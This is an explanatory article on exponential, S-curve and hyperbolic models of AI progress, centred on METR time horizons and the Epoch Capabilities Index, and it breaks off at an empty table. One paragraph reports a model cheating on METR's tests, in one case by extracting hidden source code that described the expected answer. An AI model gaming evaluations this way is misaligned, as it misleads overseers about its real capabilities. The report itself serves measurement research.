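# Exponential, S-curve and faster-than-exponential models of AI progress, and why linear models can underestimate social damage

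## The growth curves and the scales on which AI progress is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what successive AI systems can do. Several organisations measure it, and forecasters extend the measurements by choosing a type of equation, fitting it to past data and using it to calculate later values. The type of equation is called the forecast's functional form, and most of the debate is about four of them. Under exponential growth, AI improves by the same factor every year. Under an S-curve, the improvement eventually levels off. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the yearly factor itself increases, and under linear growth, each year adds about the same amount. More than one of these forms can fit the same few years of data yet produce very different forecasts. A further question is how much damage a given amount of progress does to society, and whether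 a forecaster who assumes linear growth will underestimate it.

### Four curves

Write *y* for the quantity that grows and *t* for time. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

*y* = *a* + *bt*

Here *a* is the starting value and *b* is the gain per period. A process grows this way when the gain does not depend on the current value, as when a crew lays one kilometre of road a month.

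Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period:

*y* = *a*·e^(*ct*)

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its current size, as with compound interest. Its doubling time is constant and equals ln 2 / *c* (ln 2 is about 0.69), where *c* is the constant of proportionality.

A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has a ceiling *K*:

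*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

An S-curve arises when compounding growth runs into a limit, because growth then depends on both how much already exists and how much room is left. A rumour spreads slowly while few people know it, fastest when half the town does, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell. The half-way moment, *t*₀, is the inflection point, after which growth slows.

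Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date *T*:

*y* = *a* / (*T* − *t*)

Hyperbolic growth requires a feedback stronger than compounding, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises in proportion to *y*. The curve reaches infinity at a finite time *T*, and *y* doubles whenever the time left before *T* halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. Nothing physical does this, so *T* is best read as the date by which the equation must have stopped applying. Other faster-than-exponential (superexponential) curves also have shrinking doubling times but need not reach infinity.

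The four can start out looking alike. In this table each begins at 1 and reaches 2 after a year:

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 | – |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 41 | – |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 74 | – |

The logistic column stays close to the exponential one for about four years, and someone with slightly noisy data from that period could not tell the two curves apart.

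### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 50 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln *y* = ln *a* + *ct*, the equation of a straight line, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth. Linear growth gets less steep there, a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens, and a hyperbolic curve still bends upward.

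Charts of AI progress often need a logarithmic axis to fit the data. The best-known one plots the length of software task that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this length rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its 2025 model o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings. On a linear axis 11 centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit 0.03 millimetres above the bottom.

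### The time horizon

The chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. It measures an AI system's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

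To measure how long tasks take people, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The more than 800 timed attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of tasks without usable timings. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

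AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, with software that gives them tools to work with. A scoring program grades the attempts, and METR turns each grade into a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that fall, separately for each system:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

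In this formula, *p* is the chance of success, *t* is now the time the task takes humans, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the formula to find *h*, the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is σ(0), which is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. On the curve, o3 then has about an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

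The logistic function σ describes how one system's results vary with task length. The formula does not include calendar time, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. The trend over time appears only when METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit does not use release dates, so the exponential growth in the chart (a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025) comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the method.

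People commonly misread the time horizon in a few ways. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI runs, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Doing more tasks of the same length does not increase the horizon, since METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Nor does a 50% horizon of two hours mean that an AI has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first task suite. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

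METR's time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the line up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The longest horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on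 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored as a percentage. The research group Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Tracking progress over a longer period therefore requires combining benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does with 41 of them.

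The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Suppose one pupil scores 60% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one. The marks alone cannot rank them. But if other pupils sat both exams and did much worse on the second, an examiner can work out how much harder it was, and the pupil who took it comes out ahead. Epoch AI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams, and solves for every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The formula that Epoch AI uses is

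expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

with *C* for the model's capability, *D* for the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* for how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Release dates and computing power play no part.

Epoch AI sets the units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (made by the company Anthropic) at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 and scoring other models relative to them. The scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C. The index also reduces all ability to a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that this cannot be strictly true. They found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and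 lower than predicted on one that involves images. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, which uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

The two formulas are nearly the same, with log *h* in place of *C* and log *t* in place of *D*, but their difficulty ratings come from different sources. METR bases them on how long humans take to do the tasks, which gives its results a unit that people understand. Epoch AI infers them from AI scores, so it can use benchmarks on which no human was timed.

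### One record on three scales

Since the *logarithm* of the time horizon is what corresponds to capability in the ECI, steady gains on one measure should appear as repeated multiplication on the other. They do. Ho and colleagues compared the two for models that had both, and found a close fit (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) to

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the paper's original scale, before the conversion into ECI points. Four models from their list show what this does. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97, OpenAI's o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. Those are nearly equal steps, of 0.37, 0.31 and 0.37. Put through the formula, they become horizons of about 4, 15, 46 and 181 minutes, and the steps are now 11, 31 and 135 minutes. On the first scale progress was steady; on the second it exploded. The models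 are the same.

Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the same rule of thumb for horizons at 80% success. By Epoch AI's measurement, the best ECI score rose in a straight line by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. At five points per doubling, that is about 2.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, which is a sevenfold increase annually or a doubling roughly every four months. Forecasters can therefore accurately describe progress in this period as linear if they measure it in ECI points, or as exponential if they measure it by time horizon.

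A third can describe it as an S-curve. The next table shows the time horizon implied by the five-point rule and the expected score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as a model's capability rises in equal steps on the ECI. The scores at 140, 145 and 150 points are Epoch AI's own, and the others are calculated from its formula and its estimates of the benchmark's difficulty (145.4) and slope (0.21).

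| ECI points | Time horizon, as a multiple of its value at 130 points | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 4% |
| 135 | 2 | 10% |
| 140 | 4 | 25% |
| 145 | 8 | 48% |
| 150 | 16 | 72% |
| 155 | 32 | 88% |
| 160 | 64 | 96% |
| 165 | 128 | 98% |

Growth in the first column never slows down, yet the score gains 24 percentage points between 145 and 150 and only 2 between 160 and 165. A percentage cannot pass 100, so the score must flatten whatever the underlying ability does, and under hyperbolic growth it would flatten sooner. A benchmark score that levels off near its maximum is therefore no evidence that AI ability is levelling off. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues note that a sufficiently general AI could technically have an infinite time horizon. This would not require infinite ability, only success more than half the time at tasks of every length, so that the success curve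 never falls to 50%.

The names of fitted curves can also mislead readers who don't check the axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting its candidate curves. Its "linear" fit is therefore exponential growth in hours, and its "exponential" fit is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. "Superlinear" is just as ambiguous unless the scale is specified.

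Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. On his account, saying that AI is "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. The time horizon, at least, seems to fail this test. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Data can still confirm or refute the claim that the time horizon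 doubles every so many months, because that claim names a scale, which "AI capability is growing exponentially" does not.

### Two meanings of "linear model"

In arguments about AI and society, "linear model" can mean a forecast that AI capability will grow by the same amount each year. It can also describe a damage function, which gives the social damage caused by a given level of AI capability, use and protection. With use and protection held fixed, a linear damage function makes damage proportional to capability, so each further unit of capability adds the same amount of harm. If each further unit adds more harm than the one before, the function is convex.

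A forecaster can expect capability to grow nonlinearly over time without expecting damage to grow nonlinearly with capability, or the reverse. Someone who expects time horizons to keep doubling, and damage to be proportional to the time horizon, predicts exponentially growing damage from a linear damage function. Someone who expects capability to rise linearly, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, but damage to rise with its square, predicts damage of 1, 4, 9 and 16.

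The choice of scale also affects estimates of damage. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, and damage is an obvious candidate. Because the index has no true zero, damage "proportional to the ECI" can only mean that every point adds the same amount of damage. On that assumption, the four five-point steps from 130 to 150 add equal damage. If damage is instead proportional to the time horizon, which doubles at every step, the fourth step adds eight times as much damage as the first.

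## The case for steady exponential growth

The case for steady exponential growth rests mostly on METR's chart, which Kwa and colleagues first published in March 2025. The current version of their paper covers 12 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, each among the best available at its release. The best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic axis shows these models' time horizons doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation between models (R² ≥ 0.96), with the exact figure depending on the method.

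Linear and hyperbolic growth both fit the same points poorly. A straight line from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes rises about 18 minutes a year, which would put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 73 minutes, but METR originally measured it at about 5. Kwa and colleagues also considered curves with more parameters, such as a double exponential, but with only 12 points they thought the extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve a forecast.

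A good fit to past data is weak evidence by itself, but this trend also roughly matched results that the researchers had not used to find it. They began with models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or longer, and found a doubling about every six months. However, the data covered only five doublings, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling every three months. To extend the record, they wrote 66 very short tasks that even GPT-2 could sometimes do, without first checking how AI systems performed on them. The older models' results fell roughly on the newer trend extended backwards. According to The Indian Express, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told a reporter that the organisation had not expected such a straight line and that she was not sure how long it would continue.

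Forecasts depend far more on the slope of the line than on its height. Kwa and colleagues start their example from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, AI reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, that date would be delayed by seven months, whereas a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

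### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released the 228-task suite as Time Horizon 1.1. The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-measured 14 models but kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the figure for the whole period mixes results from the two sets of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
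|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling times in the three rows differ by more than the noise expected under one steady rate, even though the 196-day average already includes the fast recent years. Judging roughly from the end points, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in about four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and another 6.5 times in the two years and eight months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

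The evidence therefore casts some doubt on the strict version of the claim, that growth has kept a single rate since 2019. It still fits a looser version, in which growth has been exponential throughout but at a rate that rose around 2023 or 2024. The looser version is less useful because the forecaster has to choose a rate. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, AI would reach one working month in two years if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and in eleven months if it doubles every 89 days.

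There are reasons to be cautious about the shorter doubling times. The post-2023 estimate fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because METR changed its tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. In notes on the method's limits that METR (2026) published the same month, Thomas Kwa relayed a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa still considered the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, one of the most important results. But he also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced growth by a factor of 2.4.

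### Why METR does not fit an S-curve

METR does not fit a logistic curve, partly because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. The early part of a logistic curve also looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The algebra bears out the second part. Well before the inflection point, the logistic formula is almost exactly

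*y* ≈ (*K*·e^(−*rt*₀))·e^(*rt*)

which is an exponential whose starting value is the expression in brackets. Early data can determine *r* and that starting value, but not the ceiling *K* and the inflection date *t*₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. Anyone who reads a ceiling off such data is mostly reading noise.

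But the same algebra weakens the first part. A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling lies only 10% below the exponential it started on, and at the inflection point it lies 50% below. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so one model measured at the inflection point could still appear to be on trend. Only several models in a row would reveal the slowdown. The absence of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how far away the ceiling is.

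### The latest measurements

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is calculated from those values.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 0.19 |
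| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h | 0.18 |

With these models included, the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, almost the same as in January. A simple check is to project o3's horizon, which was 121 minutes on the new tasks, forward a year to the date of Mythos Preview. Doubling every 196 days gives about 7 hours, every 131 days about 14, and every 89 days about 35. The 7-hour projection falls just below the interval for Mythos Preview, and the other two fall inside it. Since o3's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, even the slowest rate remains possible.

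The intervals are wide because there are too few long tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, equivalent to over a year and a half of progress at the 131-day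 doubling time.

Researchers have had the same problem estimating a different time horizon, for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them.

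Other evidence from late 2026 suggests that the growth rate is not constant. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

None of this explains why the time horizon should grow exponentially in the first place. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe a mechanism that could produce such growth. Suppose a task is a chain of *n* steps, an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The AI must then get *n* steps right in a row, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

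*n* ln *p* = ln 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Errors | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 1 in 200 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 |

When *p* is close to 1, −ln *p* is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − *p*, so *n* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the task length. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, which is METR's original trend. On a test of single steps, the same progress would appear to level off, with scores of 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and so on.

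The derivation depends on error rates continuing to halve on schedule, but it gives no reason why they should. If each halving requires multiplying computing power by a fixed factor, for example, the halvings will stay on schedule only as long as developers can keep up that rate of increase.

### Are the errors independent?

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of going wrong whatever happened before, and that the AI never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopted both assumptions for illustration and then tested the first. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right nearly every time, but by the fifteenth turn, fewer than half the runs of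 even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors.

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy from the length of a run alone, but past errors still made new ones more likely. Errors in these models are therefore not independent, and the formula overestimates how long a run they can complete without error.

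Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Another test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Constant accuracy seems a fair approximation for such models, at least for addition.

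METR's tasks are more varied. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to them, assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each AI system then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and its 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The six newer models in the table of latest measurements fit less well, with ratios from 0.10 to 0.23. They fail more of the shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

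The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an AI. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Much of the failure must therefore come from the particular task, perhaps because it needs a skill the model lacks, rather than from chance mistakes during an attempt.

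This doesn't fit the model of a task as a chain of identical steps, but horizons can still double steadily. Suppose tasks differ widely in their error rates, and each new generation of models halves every rate. A model then has the same chance of completing a task as its predecessor had of completing a similar task half as long. The whole success curve stretches by a factor of two, so the 50% and 80% horizons both double. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the two horizons, 207 and 204 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, and Kwa warns that the estimates are not fully independent.

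The assumption that AI never repairs a mistake is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model had got stuck repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Part of the growth in time horizons thus comes from recovering after errors, which the formula leaves out. People seem to benefit from this too. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he notes that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

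Recovery from errors also makes it unclear what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run may be long because the AI kept making mistakes. The compounding formula is best used to explain how small gains can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI can complete, but it is not a usable model of METR's data.

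### How long a trend should last

Even if the mechanism is correct, it is still unclear when error rates will stop improving. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the growth somewhat and the automation of AI research to speed it up, but they do not try to calculate the net effect. Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law as a default for forecasters who cannot calculate it either. Under this law, a process should last about as long again as it already has if one knows nothing else about it.

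The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. If it ends within two more years, more than 7/9 of its life is already over, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts at least another seven years is one half.

Alexander also collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, and a team from Wharton fitted an S-curve to METR's data shortly before a new model overshot it. Because he picked these cases for being wrong, they cannot show how often such forecasts are right. The airspeed record, which he also cites, did level off and remains at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

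The 22% estimate is fragile. Alexander admits that he does not know what the Pareto distribution behind it would mean for AI. The result also depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2017, which he mentions as an alternative, lowers it to 18%. The seven-year record also does not support a forecast that the faster 89-day doubling time seen since the start of 2024 will continue. That trend was less than two and a half years old when he wrote, and the same method gives it about a 45% chance of ending within two years.

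People are also unlikely to be observing this trend at a random moment. METR drew its chart during an investment boom, when AI progress was already conspicuous, and people seldom chart trends that have not yet taken off. Forecasters also know a good deal about data centres under construction and what they cost, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that a model built on such knowledge should take precedence over Lindy's law. Finally, the rule doesn't indicate the direction of a change, so the 22% has to cover the possibility that growth speeds up as well as the possibility that it plateaus.

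## The case for an S-curve

No process can grow forever, so exponential growth in AI capability must slow down at some point. Scott Alexander calls this claim technically true in an Astral Codex Ten post arguing against people who expect an early levelling-off. AI developers depend on limited resources such as chips, electricity and training data. The dispute is about when growth will slow and how capable AI will be by then.

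The history of technology makes those questions harder, because a new technology often takes over when an old one reaches its limit. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limit, then moved to another with a higher limit. Someone who correctly saw that propellers were near their top speed would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft were too. But the sequence ended with the ramjet, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop a successor.

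The Wharton team whose forecast Alexander criticised applies both ideas to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). The paper first fits a single S-curve to the whole record, then treats the record as the combined result of two technologies, each with its own S-curve.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements of 15 models, letting the ceiling, steepness and inflection date vary. The models ranged from GPT-2 (February 2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and each was among the best available when it came out. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. METR had fitted a logistic curve to its own earlier data and, according to Ge and colleagues, found an inflection point far in the future.

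Measurements from 2025 gave some support for an early inflection point. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, 94 for o3 in April, 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July, 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It rose roughly linearly, by about 13 minutes a month, as it would near the middle of a logistic curve. The doubling time also lengthened, from about 100 days between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 to about 250 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

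Those two doubling times rest on three models, each with an error margin of about a factor of two. The scale may also have exaggerated the slowdown. Steadily improving models would pass quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays almost constant, and then appear to slow down. The best models passed through that range during 2024.

The inflection date of early June 2025 also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. That date fell between the releases of o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109, so the curve must have been at slightly over 100 minutes. This puts the ceiling at about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. If that were right, AI systems would never have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a full working day.

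### Capability as a product of S-curves

The second model in the paper splits capability into two parts:

time horizon = *γ*₁ · *B* · (1 + *γ*₂ · *R*)

*B* is the strength of the base model, which developers improve mainly by adding data and enlarging the model. *R* is the strength of its reasoning, which is zero for models not trained to reason. Both follow logistic curves over time, and the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because, they argue, reasoning is of little use without a strong base model and greatly increases the value of one.

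When fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper came out. The authors interpret this to mean that base models began improving more slowly because making them larger had become too expensive, and that reasoning then drove further progress. On METR's chart, the two phases looked like one continuous exponential.

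The paper includes a theorem about how this can happen. It covers a simplified case in which *k* logistic curves are multiplied together, all equally steep, with inflection points a fixed distance *α* apart:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) · σ(*x* − 2*α*) · … · σ(*x* − *kα*), with *α* at least 2

Long before its inflection point, each curve grows like e^*x*, so at the start the product of all *k* curves grows like e^(*kx*). Each time a curve passes its inflection point, it stops contributing and the growth rate falls by one unit. With three curves, the product grows first like e^(3*x*), then like e^(2*x*), then like e^*x*, and then levels off. The product keeps multiplying until the last inflection point, after which it can grow at most fourfold. An observer in the middle would see several technologies level off while overall growth continued.

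The theorem doesn't match METR's record very well, however. With three curves, the doubling time becomes 50% longer after the first inflection point and then doubles after the second, but METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model can reproduce an acceleration only because it adds reasoning as a new source of growth in September 2024, and the theorem includes no such addition.

Ge and colleagues accept that new breakthroughs could keep exponential growth going. They read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving, as they often have over the past decade, and leave experts in the field to judge whether another is coming. This is the most persuasive part of their case, but it also limits what the S-curves can show. If new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies capability by the same factor, total capability keeps growing exponentially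 even though each technology levels off.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the predicted and measured horizons, averaged over the 15 models. The last column below gives the square root of this error, which is easier to interpret.

| Curve | What the researchers fitted it to | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
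|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | Results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic curve scores best by a wide margin, in a comparison that favours it. The table measures every curve's error in minutes, which the logistic curve was fitted to minimise. METR instead fitted its line to minimise errors in the *logarithm* of the horizon. An exponential fitted in minutes would have scored at least as well as METR's line, but the table does not include one.

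Scoring in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. An error of 20% is 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but only about one minute for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes. Once squared, the first error counts about a thousand times as much as the second. The next table shows how far a curve can miss the older models and still score well under this rule. It uses the published inflection date, along with a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early doubling time of 82 days, both chosen here to bring the curve close to the 2025 models. The published curve must be broadly similar.

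| Model | Measured horizon | Logistic curve | Error in minutes | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
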